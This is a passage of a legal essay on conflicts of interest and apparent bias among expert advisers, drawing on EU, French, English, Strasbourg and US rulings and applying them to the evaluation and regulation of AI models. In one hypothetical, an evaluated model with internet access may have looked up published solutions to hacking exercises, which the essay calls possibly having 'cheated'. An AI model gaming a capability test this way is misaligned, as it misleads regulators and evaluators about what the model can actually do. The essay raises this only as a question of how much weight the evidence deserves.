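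Companies can also appeal some ECHA decisions, such as orders to carry out more tests, to its Board of Appeal, which has both technical and legal members. They can object to a board member whom they suspect of partiality. But the board does not hear appeals against listings or classifications, so the option of appealing there cannot explain why bias played no part in the bisphenol A case.

Timing may explain some of that. PlasticsEurope sued in March 2018, a year before *August Wolff* and six years before *Hopveus*, so it could not rely on either when it drew up its case. A company suing today could cite both. The original REACH Regulation, the EU's main chemicals law of 2006, bars a committee member who declares a prejudicial interest only from voting on that item. *Hopveus* suggests that this is not enough. ECHA can set stricter rules, but if it let such a member join the debate, its decision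 would be open to challenge.

AI designations are more like the drug cases than the chemical ones, because each concerns a single company with few rivals and the advisers' discussions are confidential. An AI developer therefore has more reason than a pigment manufacturer to worry about who advises the regulator, and has fewer ways to find out who the advisers are.

### An AI test with the internet left on

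The titanium dioxide judgment would help a developer that has no evidence of the experts' conflicts of interest but can find a gap in their report. Suppose the AI Office hires an external evaluator to test how well a model can hack. The model breaks into 18 of 20 practice networks. The evaluator concludes that the model could attack real companies without human help, so the Commission orders costly safeguards. The developer then discovers that the model had internet access during the test and that solutions to most of the exercises were online.

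This could undermine the result in the same way as the clumping. If the model looked up the solutions, 18 successes are little evidence that it can break into a network that nobody has described. The developer would have to show that internet access was relevant to the result, that the test was decisive for the Commission's order, and that the evaluator's report contained no evidence that anyone had considered the problem. It would not have to prove that the model is harmless or even that the model cheated.

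The answer would be different if the evaluator had written that it checked the model's browsing records, found copied solutions in three of the 18 successes, and still considered the other 15 sufficient. Other specialists might think 15 too few, or suspect that the check had missed something. They would be disagreeing about how to judge the evidence, and the developer would probably lose, as PlasticsEurope did. It would probably also lose if the hacking test had only supported the findings of several sound experiments.

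Getting the evidence might be the hardest part. If the developer had to switch off its logging, it may not know how the evaluator set up the test. It would have to rely on the evaluator's report and whatever else the Commission discloses. A report that does not mention internet access would help the developer in court only if the developer could show from another source that the connection was on.

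If the evaluator also had a contract with a rival, the developer could make both arguments. It should keep them separate, because a careless omission is not evidence of bias and each argument can succeed without the other. The remedies would also differ. If the court annulled the decision over the overlooked internet access, the same evaluator could repeat the test offline, but a conflict of interest would require the Commission to find a new evaluator, even if the first one had run the test perfectly.

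## Rulings from France, England and Strasbourg on experts' ties

EU judges have yet to decide several questions that are likely to arise about AI experts, such as how to treat a missing declaration of interests, an evaluator who applies for a job halfway through an assessment, or an adviser who has said in public that the technology is dangerous. Courts in France and England and the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg have ruled on similar facts. Their rulings do not bind the Commission, but EU judges draw on Strasbourg case law when they interpret the Charter, and a national authority that enforces parts of the AI Act has to follow its own country's courts.

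### Missing declarations of interest

In November 2006 French doctors received a new official guideline on drugs for type 2 diabetes. A working group of 27 people, including outside doctors and staff of two health agencies, had written it. Formindep, an association that opposes industry influence on medical training, asked France's health authority, the Haute Autorité de Santé, to repeal the guideline. The authority refused in September 2009, and Formindep sued in the Conseil d'État, the country's highest administrative court.

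French law required every member of the group to declare ties to companies whose products it was discussing. It also barred outside experts from handling a question in which they had a direct or indirect interest. Formindep gave the court evidence that some members had ties to companies in diabetes care, and the court ordered the authority to produce all the declarations. The authority could produce them for only 23 of the 27 members, and it offered nothing else that would let the judges check whether the other four had ties. The Conseil d'État (2011) therefore ruled on 27 April that the procedure behind the guideline was irregular, and gave the authority 15 days to repeal the guideline.

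The judges did not find that any of the 27 had a conflict of interest. They could not tell whether the four members had conflicts, and they held this against the authority because it should have had the records. The judgment does not say whether the four were among the people whose ties Formindep had documented. Lenzer's *French guidelines are withdrawn after court finds potential bias among authors* goes further than the judgment by attributing the ruling to potential bias and undeclared conflicts of interest.

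The missing documents might not have been enough for Formindep to win without its own evidence, which gave the judges a reason to ask for the declarations. The General Court reasoned similarly in the Aplidin case, but its judgment no longer stands. An AI developer could therefore cite the French ruling in an EU case only as an example of how another court dealt with the problem.

The French court also rejected the authority's arguments that nobody could challenge a mere guideline and that Formindep was too late because an earlier refusal to repeal the guideline had become final. Guidelines have real effects because doctors have a professional duty to provide care in line with established science, which such guidelines help to define. And each refusal to repeal a general rule creates a new opportunity to sue. The court could therefore rule against the guideline in 2011 because of a gap in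 the records from 2006. By contrast, a developer that wants an AI designation annulled has only about two months to sue.

The ruling also affected other guidelines. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *La HAS retire sa recommandation Alzheimer* reports that three weeks later the authority withdrew its advice on Alzheimer's disease, after Formindep had challenged that advice over the experts' interests too. A January 2016 law requires the authority's ethics officer to check the declarations of interests at least once a year, according to the Haute Autorité de Santé's *Rapport annuel déontologue 2017* (2018).

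The Conseil d'État limited the rule in November 2013, in a case brought by the drug company Novartis. It said that a late or unpublished declaration does not in itself show a breach of impartiality, according to the text reproduced in the Revue générale du droit. This is compatible with the Formindep diabetes ruling, because judges can still read a late declaration, whereas in Formindep they had none to read.

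Suppose the AI Office hires six people to test company A's model. Company A finds a conference programme that lists one of them as an adviser to its rival, company B. The Office can produce only five declarations of interests, because one tester has left and nobody can find the form. Under the French approach, company A would not have to prove that the tester whose declaration is missing had any ties. The Office might still save its decision by obtaining a full list of that tester's past clients, but this would be much harder two years later than on the day of the appointment. The Office would be safer collecting every declaration before the work starts and keeping it until nobody can challenge the decision.

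### An economist's job enquiry

A complete set of declarations does not help if an expert's situation changes during the work. This happened in an English case from 2000 known as *Re Medicaments (No 2)*. A judge, an accountant and an economist sat as a special court to decide whether makers of over-the-counter medicines could keep setting minimum shop prices. The Director General of Fair Trading, a public official, wanted to end the practice, and two trade associations defended it.

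Much of the case depended on how many small pharmacies would close if prices fell. Almost all the Director General's evidence on this came from the consultancy Frontier Economics, which predicted few closures and thought lower prices would more than make up for them. The trade associations' economists considered its method unsound.

On Friday 3 November, a month into the trial, the economist on the court telephoned Frontier to ask about part-time work. She said later that she had forgotten the firm's role in the case, and realised the problem only when an assistant named one of its directors, who was an expert witness. The following Tuesday she told the judge, who had her inform both sides. She also wrote to Frontier that it could not consider her application until after the trial. Frontier replied that it had no suitable vacancy. She then offered to promise not to join the firm for two years,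 or longer if either side wished.

The trade associations asked her to stand down, but the court on which she sat refused. It believed her explanation and reasoned that she had no cause to favour Frontier once a job there was out of the question. The Court of Appeal reversed that decision in *Director General Of Fair Trading v Proprietary Association Of Great Britain* (2000). Nobody had accused the economist of actual bias, so the issue was apparent bias, and the judges restated the test of the fair-minded and informed observer.

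On that test, the lower court should have asked what the observer would make of the economist's explanation, rather than trying to decide whether she was telling the truth. The observer would find it hard to believe that she would have called Frontier if she had remembered its role. But it was equally hard to believe that she had forgotten, since an important report in her reading for the trial mentioned the firm repeatedly. Because her explanation was so hard to accept, it added to the concern.

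Giving up the prospect of a job at Frontier did not solve the problem either. By applying, the economist had shown that she thought well of the firm, and she might "consciously or unconsciously" consider its experts more reliable than the opposing experts. A promise not to work there would not change that opinion. The observer might also suspect that she still hoped to join the firm one day. Her first letter had only postponed the application, and Frontier's reply might have reflected embarrassment rather than a lack of vacancies.

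The other two members also had to stand down, because she must have discussed the economic issues with them. This was expensive, since the documents filled about 170 bundles and nearly all the factual witnesses whom the parties wanted to question had already appeared. The Court of Appeal expressed "great regret" but did not weigh the waste against the risk of bias, because the Director General's lawyer had not asked it to. The ruling therefore does not settle whether expense could ever justify upholding a procedure affected by a risk of bias.

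The result seems harsh on someone who reported herself within days, but a softer rule would require judges to guess what she was thinking. English courts have long tried to avoid such guesswork. The Court of Appeal discussed a dangerous-driving case from 1924, in which a magistrates' clerk belonged to a law firm that was suing the defendant over the same accident. The clerk went with the magistrates when they left to consider their verdict. The court accepted their sworn statement that they had not consulted him, but still quashed the conviction. As in *Hopveus*, what had happened in the confidential discussion did not matter.

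Under the 1924 ruling, the conviction would have stood if the defendant's side had known about the clerk and kept quiet in the hope of an acquittal. The trade associations in the medicines case objected three days after they learned of the telephone call. An AI developer that knows of an evaluator's tie should object just as quickly, because a court may reject a complaint made only after a bad result.

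In 2001 the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, adopted the test in *Porter v Magill* with a small change in wording. The case concerned a local government auditor, so the test also applies to people who aren't judges. A 2012 ruling from Saint Vincent, in the Caribbean, listed in the legal database vLex, urges great caution in applying such rules to a commission of inquiry. A regulator could argue that an evaluator is more like a commission, which investigates and reports, than like a court. That argument would be weaker if the regulator simply adopted the evaluator's conclusions.

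### An AI evaluator who applies for a job

Suppose a British regulator is deciding whether to restrict company A's model. The company says its safeguards work, but a testing firm says users can get round them. The regulator asks an outside specialist which side has the better evidence, and while assessing it, the specialist emails the testing firm to ask about a job. This is very close to the medicines case. A court would probably find apparent bias even if the firm said no and the specialist reported the email the next morning.

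If the specialist had applied to A's rival, company B, the link to the evidence would be less direct, since B is not a witness. But B would benefit if the regulator restricted A's model, and the specialist might want to impress B. A would have a strong argument if its model and B's compete for the same customers. If the specialist had applied to A itself, A would have no reason to complain, though B or a campaign group might. English courts let such challengers sue more readily than EU courts do.

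Who made the first contact also matters. If a recruiter from B sends the specialist an unsolicited message and gets no answer, the observer learns nothing about the specialist's preferences. A reply suggesting they talk after the evaluation would be much more damaging, because it postpones the application, as the economist's first letter did. A specialist who wants to keep working on the case should refuse clearly and report the contact.

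An AI regulator could copy the EMA's rule on members who plan to join a drug company and exclude the specialist immediately, but the English ruling suggests that the specialist may already have influenced the rest of the team. If the specialist has spent six weeks discussing the results with four colleagues, the regulator may have to replace all five. It could reduce this risk by having team members test the model separately and write down their findings before comparing them. A colleague who had never discussed the case with the specialist would have a good argument for staying on the team.

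### A board that judged its colleagues

The economist had only hoped to work for a firm with a role in the case, but in the European Court of Human Rights' *Sara Lind Eggertsdóttir v. Iceland* (2007), several advisers already worked for the hospital whose conduct was in dispute. The applicant was born in 1998 at the state-owned National and University Hospital in Reykjavík and soon proved to be severely disabled. Her parents sued on her behalf, saying that staff had reacted too slowly to her lack of oxygen before birth and had then left a catheter bent in an artery for about 32 hours.

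The district court rejected the first claim but accepted the second and awarded her about €340,000. The state appealed, submitting statements by two of the hospital's doctors that criticised the judgment. The hospital's chief medical executive had apparently endorsed these statements. Iceland's Supreme Court found the medical evidence unclear and sent 19 questions to the State Medico-Legal Board, whose legal role was to advise courts on medicine.

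Four of the board's nine members worked at the hospital. Three of them formed the chamber that prepared the answers, and they decided themselves that they could take part. The board thought staff had reacted late to a warning before the birth, but found no fault with the catheter. The Supreme Court gave this opinion significant weight and cancelled the compensation. It pointed out that most of Iceland's medical experts worked at the hospital, that the four came from other departments, and that nobody had shown that they had been improperly influenced.

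The Strasbourg judges unanimously found a breach of the right to a fair hearing. The European Convention on Human Rights requires an impartial court but does not expressly require impartial experts, so the judges considered how much the board mattered in the case. The board had a special legal status, and its opinion carried more weight than that of a witness called by one side. The board's lack of neutrality therefore put the family at a disadvantage and compromised the Supreme Court's impartiality.

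A shared employer would not always have been enough. The European Court of Human Rights distinguished this case from earlier ones in which an expert only worked for a public authority involved in the dispute. Here the four had to judge their own colleagues' performance and help decide whether their employer was liable, after a superior had publicly sided with the hospital in the lawsuit.

Iceland argued that a country of 300,000 people could not find enough specialists without links to its main hospital. The family pointed out that Icelandic doctors also worked abroad, and that the health authorities had consulted two of them on this case. The judges refused to accept practical difficulties as a reason to lower the standard of impartiality.

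The Court of Justice was more sympathetic to a similar argument in its 2023 Aplidin judgment, but the two rulings can be reconciled because the hospital in Aplidin was not being judged, whereas the Icelandic doctors were helping a court decide a claim about their own hospital. A regulator can therefore cite a shortage of AI experts to justify lenient general rules, but the shortage is unlikely to excuse using people to judge their own employer.

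The Strasbourg court awarded the family €75,000 for distress and the lost chance of a better result, plus some costs, which was much less than the district court had awarded. The judges could not say how the case would have ended with a neutral board. The case also led Iceland to change how it resolves medical disputes, according to the Council of Europe's *Fair trial breach leads to better approach to resolving medical disputes*.

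An AI regulator could create the same problem when it reviews its own evidence. Suppose a testing firm reports that company A's model could help someone make a biological weapon. Company A says the testers misread the results, and the firm's director writes to the AI Office to defend the report. The Office then asks three other employees of the firm to check it. They may be excellent scientists who had no part in the first test, but to agree with company A, they would have to tell their own director that the firm was wrong. The Office should ask another organisation instead. If the three were testing a different model for the first time, their employer would matter much less.

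The Office should also not let the three decide for themselves whether they are suitable. The Icelandic doctors ruled on their own position, and the English economist sat on the court that first rejected the complaint about her. Neither appeal ruling rested on this alone, but in both cases an independent person might have stopped the problem before it ruined months or years of work.

### When an expert has an opinion but no stake

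The experts in these cases had ties to companies or employers, whereas the complaint in *Fraser v NICE* was mainly about what the experts believed. NICE, which advises the National Health Service in England on treatment, published a guideline in 2007 on chronic fatigue syndrome, also known as ME. It recommended cognitive behavioural therapy, a form of talking therapy, and graded exercise therapy, in which patients gradually do more physical activity. Many patients said exercise made them worse.

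Two patients, Douglas Fraser and Kevin Short, challenged the guideline in the High Court. They argued that the group that wrote it was biased or appeared to be, that the guideline was irrational given the evidence, and that the group had not properly considered the nature of the illness. Mr Justice Simon dismissed the claim on 13 March 2009 in *Fraser v National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence*.

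*High court rejects challenge to NICE guidelines on chronic fatigue syndrome* (Dyer, 2009) reports that the patients had alleged that the experts were biased against other treatments and had closed minds. The judge called these claims "unfounded" and said that they damaged the experts and might make other health professionals hesitate to work in the field. That worry is reasonable, especially where few people have the necessary knowledge, but it would not justify rejecting a well-supported complaint.

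The medical advice later changed. While NICE was rewriting the guideline, it received more than 1,700 complaints about the new committee's impartiality. A panel led by NICE's chief executive reviewed the appointments and found them acceptable (NICE, 2021). The new committee advised against exercise programmes with fixed increases and said that cognitive behavioural therapy was not a cure. Three of its professional members resigned after NICE approved the text. This time many of the objections came from professionals. *Anomalies in the review process and interpretation of the evidence*, an article by a large group of researchers and doctors, criticises the committee's treatment of the evidence.

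The change does not suggest a miscarriage of justice in 2009, although Black's *Orthodoxy on trial II* argues that it does. The patients challenged the way NICE had produced the guideline, and a group can approach the evidence with an open mind and still give advice that its successors reject. But the two guidelines do show why people care about experts' opinions, because the choice of committee members may affect the advice even if none of them stands to gain money.

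Courts have good reasons to treat opinions more leniently than financial interests. An expert who owns shares in a company gains when it does well, regardless of the evidence. An opinion may be based on evidence, and new evidence can change it. Opinions are also easier for others to notice and answer, because experts publish them. Excluding every expert with an opinion would leave few to consult.

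English law makes the difference clear for judges. Since an 1852 case about a canal company, a judge with a financial interest in the outcome has had to stand aside automatically, whatever an observer would think. The House of Lords extended this rule in 1999, in the extradition case of the former Chilean dictator Augusto Pinochet. One of the judges was a director of a charity controlled by Amnesty International, which had joined the case. The House set aside its earlier decision because of that position, not because of the judge's opinions on human rights.

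The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg pays more attention to the size of a financial interest. *Sigríður Elín Sigfúsdóttir v. Iceland* (2020) concerned a bank manager convicted of crimes connected with a bank's collapse. The Court found that one of the five Icelandic judges in her case had lost a significant amount in the collapse, which breached the requirement of objective impartiality, but that another judge's modest loss did not breach it. An AI expert with a few hundred euros of a developer's shares would be less open to challenge than one whose savings depend on them, though an authority would do better to exclude both than to argue about the sum.

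Still, the distinction does not protect every opinion. In the medicines case, the Court of Appeal said that bias can take many forms, including irrational prejudice and a preference for one witness. The economist's high opinion of Frontier was part of the problem, apart from any hope of a salary. An expert can also hold a view that no evidence would change. US courts likewise ask whether an official had an unalterably closed mind, which is hard to prove.

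A researcher who has written that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, or that such fears are exaggerated, should therefore normally be able to advise on whether a particular model poses systemic risk. Signing an open letter for stricter rules would probably not change this, because the letter does not determine what tests of a new model will show. A researcher who has criticised an earlier version of company A's model is more open to challenge, but could still honestly say that the new version is better.

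It would be different if the researcher had posted, a week before the evaluation, that the regulator must ban A's new model whatever the tests find, because the researcher would then have committed to a result in this particular case. A developer that relied only on the researcher's general pessimism would be making much the same argument as the patients in *Fraser*, and would probably lose.

Cases are harder when an expert's opinion brings in money. A researcher may run a non-profit whose donors give because it warns about dangerous models, or a company that sells safety tests and would gain customers if the regulator designated more models. The developer should base its challenge on the funding or sales and show how they depend on the decision about its model. A company that expects a contract to retest that model has an obvious stake, while a non-profit with a steady grant for general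 research has a much weaker one, even if its director is the developer's best-known critic.

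## The US tobacco committee and its report on menthol cigarettes

Three members of a US committee that reported on menthol cigarettes in 2011 had been paid to testify against tobacco companies and had ties to makers of products that help people stop smoking. The cigarette makers Lorillard and R.J. Reynolds sued over the three members' appointment. The companies won in 2014 but lost on appeal in 2016, because they could not show that the committee had harmed them or was about to.

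### The committee's task

In 2009 Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authority over tobacco and banned every cigarette flavour except tobacco and menthol. *Into the Ashtray* (Gaulkin, Petrikovsky and Clissold, 2025) explains that Congress exempted menthol partly because nobody knew what an immediate ban would do. Congress let the FDA restrict menthol later on the basis of scientific evidence, and set up the Tobacco Products Scientific Advisory Committee to study the question first. The FDA had to consider the committee's report but did not have to follow it.

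Judge Richard Leon of the federal district court in Washington gives the most detailed account of the committee in *Lorillard Inc v. United States Food and Drug Administration* (Leon, 2014). Nine of the twelve members could vote. The other three represented tobacco manufacturers and growers and could only advise. Congress barred people who had taken money from a tobacco company in the previous 18 months from serving as voting members, but it set no similar rule for money from the industry's competitors or from lawyers suing the industry.

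The FDA announced the committee's voting members in March 2010. Tobacco companies objected at once, and Lorillard and Reynolds sued in February 2011, a month before the committee adopted its report. The committee found too little evidence to say that menthol cigarettes are more harmful than ordinary ones. But it concluded that menthol makes people more likely to start smoking and less likely to quit, and that removing menthol cigarettes from the market would benefit public health. It did not recommend any particular regulation.

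### The three members' ties

The facts about the three members were largely undisputed. Neal Benowitz, a pharmacologist, advised drug companies on stop-smoking products, and while on the committee he advised affiliates of Pfizer and GlaxoSmithKline. By June 2010, lawyers suing tobacco companies had listed him as a witness in 585 pending cases. Jack Henningfield, an addiction specialist, also advised drug companies and part-owned a company that was developing a nicotine replacement product. He was due to testify in 350 cases. Jonathan Samet, the chair, had received grants from GlaxoSmithKline and, until 2009, fees from Pfizer, but did not consult for either while on the committee. He was due to testify in two cases.

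Federal ethics rules bar officials, including advisory committee members, from working on a matter that will have a "direct and predictable effect" on their own finances. The causal link must be close and the possibility of a gain or loss must be real, but the amount is irrelevant. The FDA had checked the members before each meeting and found no conflict of interest over menthol. An ethics official had advised the agency that even a complete ban on menthol cigarettes could not be shown to increase demand for stop-smoking products.

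Leon thought this defied common sense. About three in ten American smokers smoked menthols, and the committee expected many of them to try to quit if menthols were no longer sold. Drug companies would then sell more stop-smoking products and, in Leon's view, want more advice from their consultants. The last step in his argument is the weakest, since a company whose product sells well does not necessarily need more help designing it. But a consultant who hopes for more work still has a reason not to upset the client.

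### Paid testimony as a conflict of interest

The FDA had asked only whether the committee's work would affect a member's fees in a given lawsuit. Leon considered this too narrow for Benowitz and Henningfield, who had testified about menthol before and could expect to do so again in many more cases. If the committee had cleared menthol, tobacco companies' lawyers could have quoted its report against them in those trials. The two therefore had a financial incentive to keep the report from undermining their testimony. Leon added that the ethics rules do not disqualify every scientist who has ever been an expert witness, only those who have testified repeatedly on the same subject and expect to do so again.

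The blog Tobacco Analysis (2014) accepted that the drug company work was a conflict of interest but disagreed that the testimony was one. That view has some merit, because lawyers look for scientists who already hold a useful opinion, so the opinion may well come before the money. But a scientist who formed an opinion honestly can still lose income by changing it. This is a serious concern when the scientist has hundreds of cases ahead, but much less so when there are only two.

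An AI regulator could face the same problem. Suppose a psychologist regularly testifies for families suing chatbot companies, has agreed to testify in 40 more cases, and joins a federal committee on whether chatbots harm teenagers. Under Leon's reasoning, the psychologist has a financial conflict of interest. There would be no such conflict if the psychologist had testified only once, three years ago. There would probably be none if the 40 cases were about copyright, because nothing the committee wrote about teenagers would affect that testimony.

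Past work can still create what US rules call an appearance conflict, which exists if a reasonable person who knew the relevant facts would question the expert's impartiality. This is close to the English test for apparent bias. Leon found that all three members had such a conflict, and the FDA had not considered the question. Leon also treated critical newspaper columns as strong evidence of the conflict. This is less convincing, because companies can encourage bad press and columnists do not always know the relevant facts.

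### The order to replace the committee

The companies had also relied on the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 (FACA), which requires advisory committees to be balanced and open. They said that the committee was not balanced, had met in private and had withheld documents. Leon did not rule on these claims, because the breach of the ethics rules was enough to decide the case. In a 1989 case, three appeal judges had given three different answers on whether and how courts can enforce the balance requirement, so that claim would have been difficult. Public Citizen, a consumer group, argued that FACA does not let judges assess scientists' views for balance.

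Leon ordered the FDA to reconstitute the committee and, unusually, barred the agency from using the menthol report. The appeal court had warned in an earlier case that judges should rarely forbid the use of a committee's report, partly because doing so wastes the committee's work. Leon answered that rejecting a report is not a waste when several of its authors had clear conflicts of interest. The judgment does not identify any passage that the three members had distorted.

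The FDA appealed, but it also rechecked all the voting members. In March 2015 four of them resigned or lost their seats, according to Associated Press' *4 members of FDA tobacco panel leave after ruling*. Benowitz and Henningfield had already left. Tobacco Reporter's *FDA changes TPSAC membership to address conflicts of interest* names the four, and only Samet had been a target of the lawsuit. The ruling therefore led the FDA to lose three experts whom the lawsuit had not challenged. Myers (2015), in *FDA Errs in Removing Highly Qualified Scientists from Tobacco Advisory Committee*, blamed both the judge and the FDA's "overly cautious interpretation" of the ruling. The FDA had good reason to be cautious after losing the case, but the result supports the worry about losing experts.

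### Why the appeal court refused to decide

To bring a case in a US federal court, a challenger must have standing, which requires a concrete injury that has happened or is imminent, that the defendant caused, and that the court can remedy. In January 2016, three judges of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeal court, held that the companies had not shown such an injury. The opinion by Williams (2016), *R. J. Reynolds Tobacco Company v. United States Food and Drug Administration*, deals with three claimed injuries.

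The companies mainly feared that the report would lead to a ban. Under US law, people whom an agency has denied a procedural protection do not have to prove that the agency would otherwise have decided differently, but they must still face a distinct and imminent risk. In 2016 the FDA had not adopted any rule on menthol and might never do so, and if it did, the report would be only one of the things it had to consider. Even if the appointments had made a ban more likely, a ban was not imminent. The companies could raise their complaints about bias if the FDA imposed one.

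The companies also objected that the three members had seen their confidential information and might pass it to competitors or use it when testifying as witnesses. But the companies could prove only that the members had received the information, not that anyone had misused it or would do so. Disclosing it would be a crime, and the court is reluctant to assume that people will break the law.

Finally, the companies said that the members had shaped the report to support their work as witnesses and consultants. They pointed to hundreds of pending lawsuits but could identify only two that involved a menthol smoker. In one case Henningfield had mentioned the report, but had also said that the testimony on menthol would be the same as before. The companies had not disputed this, and they could cross-examine the witnesses about the report. The companies also had no good evidence that the report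 had damaged their reputations. Williams contrasted them with a politician in a 1987 Supreme Court case who wanted to show foreign films that the government had labelled "political propaganda", and who had polling data showing that he could lose votes because of the label.

The two courts reached opposite results on much the same facts because Leon asked whether the members had something to gain from the report, while Williams asked whether the companies had lost something because of it. Henningfield's statement, for example, suggests that the report did not make the testimony more damaging to the companies, but it does not answer Leon's concern that a different report might have made the testimony less valuable.

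The appeal court set aside Leon's judgment and both orders without deciding whether the FDA had broken the ethics rules. A later judge may find Leon's reasoning persuasive but does not have to follow it. The FDA can formally waive some conflicts of interest, and the companies' own lawyer doubted at the hearing that the companies would have had a claim if it had done so here. This was only one side's concession, but it suggests that a US agency could protect an AI committee by openly waiving an expert's conflict. That would be much riskier in the EU after *Hopveus*.

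The Washington Legal Foundation, which supported the companies, had warned that such an outcome would end meaningful judicial enforcement of the laws on impartial advice. That was an overstatement, because a company can still challenge a final rule based on the advice. But if an agency publishes a report and never acts on it, the companies criticised in the report may never get a court to hear their complaint.

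### What became of the menthol ban

After the appeal, the FDA could use the report again, as the law firm Venable pointed out in *FDA Dodges a Bullet* (2016), but the agency had already begun to work around the report. While the lawsuit was pending, its own scientists reviewed the evidence separately, and outside experts peer-reviewed their work. In 2018 the first Trump administration announced a plan to ban menthol cigarettes but later dropped it. The FDA formally proposed a ban in 2022.

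FDA's *Tobacco Product Standard for Menthol in Cigarettes* (2022) says in a footnote that the agency read the committee's report but "did not rely directly" on it. The agency had done a new review of studies from 1980 to 2021, again with outside peer review, and reached broadly the same conclusions as the committee. If the ban had become final, the cigarette makers would have had standing to challenge it, but the FDA could have answered that its case did not depend on the three members. So although the companies lost their lawsuit, they still made the report much less useful to the agency.

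The proposed ban then failed for political reasons. The Examination's *How Big Tobacco flooded the FDA with public comments* (2026) reports that the FDA received about 175,000 comments on the proposal, 97% of them form letters against it. The Biden administration postponed the ban indefinitely in April 2024, an election year, and the second Trump administration withdrew it in January 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Anti-Tobacco Groups Drop Suit Over FDA Delay in Banning Menthol* (2025) reports that health groups that had sued to force the FDA to act dropped their case that October. Because the FDA issued no final rule, the courts did not consider the members' conflicts of interest again.

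An AI regulator could copy the FDA's approach. If it discovers that a committee member works for a rival of the developer, it can have its own staff analyse the evidence again and explain that its decision rests on their work. This takes time, and the staff will probably have read the committee's report. But reading it is less of a problem than discussing the case in private with the conflicted member, because outsiders can compare the public report with the staff's analysis.

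### When an AI developer could sue

Suppose a federal committee advises that company A's model is too dangerous to sell, and one committee member is a consultant to A's rival, company B. If the responsible agency has not acted on the advice, A is in the same position as the cigarette makers and will probably have to wait to sue, much as a developer in the EU usually cannot challenge a preparatory step. If the agency orders A to stop selling the model, the order injures A immediately. A can then argue that the member's conflict of interest made the order unlawful, though the agency may reply that it relied on other evidence.

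The harder case is a published evaluation that costs the developer money although nobody has ordered anything. Suppose a federal testing institute reports that A's model is easy to hack, and the lead tester advises B. Three hospitals then cancel their contracts with A in letters that cite the report. This is far better evidence than the cigarette makers had, because lost sales are a concrete injury and the letters link them to the report. The institute could say that the hospitals made their own choice, but it would struggle to deny that the report prompted it. A would also have to show that a court order could help, for example because the hospitals would reconsider if the institute withdrew the report. On these facts, A would probably have standing.

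A fall in A's share price would be less reliable evidence. Leon accepted a share price fall as an injury to Lorillard, but the companies dropped the claim on appeal, so the higher court never ruled on it. Share prices also move for many reasons. When news spread in January 2025 that the menthol ban would not go ahead, Altria's shares rose by at most 1.9% that day and British American Tobacco's by 0.4%, according to Bloomberg Law's *Menthol Cigarette Ban Proposal Nixed by Trump Administration* (2025). If the end of a proposed ban moves share prices so little, the effect of one tester's conflict of interest would be hard to isolate.

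Even if A had standing, the court might not rule on the tester. The Administrative Procedure Act, under which the cigarette makers sued, generally lets courts review only final agency action, and a report with no legal consequences often does not qualify. For this reason, another federal appeal court in 2002 ordered the dismissal of a tobacco industry challenge to a government report on second-hand smoke. Lorillard and Reynolds tried to avoid this problem by challenging the appointments instead of the report. Leon accepted that the appointments were final agency action, and the appeal court did not need to address the point. A could likewise challenge the institute's choice of tester, but it could not be confident of success. If a private organisation had published the evaluation on its own initiative, A could not use the Act, because it covers only federal agencies.

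## US advisory committees reshaped by the government

The cigarette makers objected to three members of a committee. In other US cases, challengers have objected to most or all of the members because they thought the government had picked its experts to get the advice it wanted. This kind of challenge does not depend on anyone's finances. An official who appoints only people with one opinion knows in advance what they will recommend, even if they have no ties to any company and believe everything they write.

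### What FACA requires

The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) applies when the president or a federal agency sets up or uses a group to get advice, whatever the group is called. The group needs a charter that describes its task. It must normally announce its meetings, hold them in public and let people read its records, but it can close a meeting to protect trade secrets or national security. A committee on AI models would probably close meetings often.

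A committee's members must be "fairly balanced" in the points of view they represent and the functions the committee performs. A committee that checks the statistics in safety tests, for example, needs good statisticians more than it needs a delegate from every interest group. The agency must also prevent the official who appoints the members, or any special interest, from inappropriately influencing the advice.

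Agencies still have a lot of freedom to choose and remove committee members. The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) has no list of people who may not serve, and the official who appointed a member can usually remove them at any time. An administration that dislikes a committee's advice can therefore replace its members, but the new committee must also be balanced.

### Whether judges can enforce balance

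FACA does not define fair balance, and courts disagree about whether judges can enforce it. In 1989, three appeal judges gave three different answers in *Public Citizen v. National Advisory Committee on Microbiological Criteria for Foods*. Consumer groups complained that this food safety committee included people with ties to food companies but no consumer advocates. Judge Silberman thought the law gave judges no standard for deciding this. Judge Edwards thought the law did provide a standard and that the committee failed to meet it. The third judge found the balance good enough for a technical committee, so the consumer groups lost.

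In 2008, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit took a view like Silberman's when a public health group challenged the make-up of committees that advise on trade. The First Circuit took the opposite view in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. Wheeler* in 2020. It accepted that an agency can balance a committee in many ways, but held that judges can still ask whether the balance it chose is fair, given the committee's job.

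Some challenges to advisory committees are easy to decide once a court agrees to review them. In 2020 the Justice Department ran a commission on policing whose members all came from law enforcement. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia concluded in its *Memorandum Opinion* that the government had met neither the balance nor the openness requirement.

The choice of court may therefore decide a case. Several leading AI developers are based in California, where the Ninth Circuit's ruling would make a claim about balance difficult. But people who sue a federal agency can often choose between their home district and Washington. The groups that challenged the government's climate advisers and its vaccine advisers both sued in Massachusetts, where judges must follow the First Circuit.

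### A conflict-of-interest rule that was itself unlawful

In October 2017 Scott Pruitt, then head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), barred scientists who held EPA research grants from the agency's advisory committees. He said members of three committees had received about $77 million in such grants over three years. Concern about the grants was reasonable, since a researcher who hopes to have one renewed may not want to annoy the agency. But the rule did not bar scientists who took money from the companies the EPA regulates, and it exempted grant holders from state, local and tribal governments.

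A group of doctors and scientists sued the EPA. A district judge dismissed their case in 2019, but the D.C. Circuit reversed that decision in April 2020 in *Physicians for Social Responsibility v. Wheeler*. Federal ethics rules already generally allowed scientists with grants to advise on broad questions, such as how much air pollution is safe, as long as the advice did not specially affect their own grant. The EPA had long accepted this. The court held that an agency may change its position, but must acknowledge the change and give good reasons for it. It found that the EPA had not explained why the existing rules were no longer enough, and had ignored the possibility that the scientists who win its grants are the ones best qualified to advise it.

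A federal judge in New York had struck down the ban two months earlier for similar reasons, and the EPA dropped it that summer. In the First Circuit's 2020 case on the same ban, scientists argued that excluding so many academics tilted the committees towards industry, but the court decided only that judges could hear the argument.

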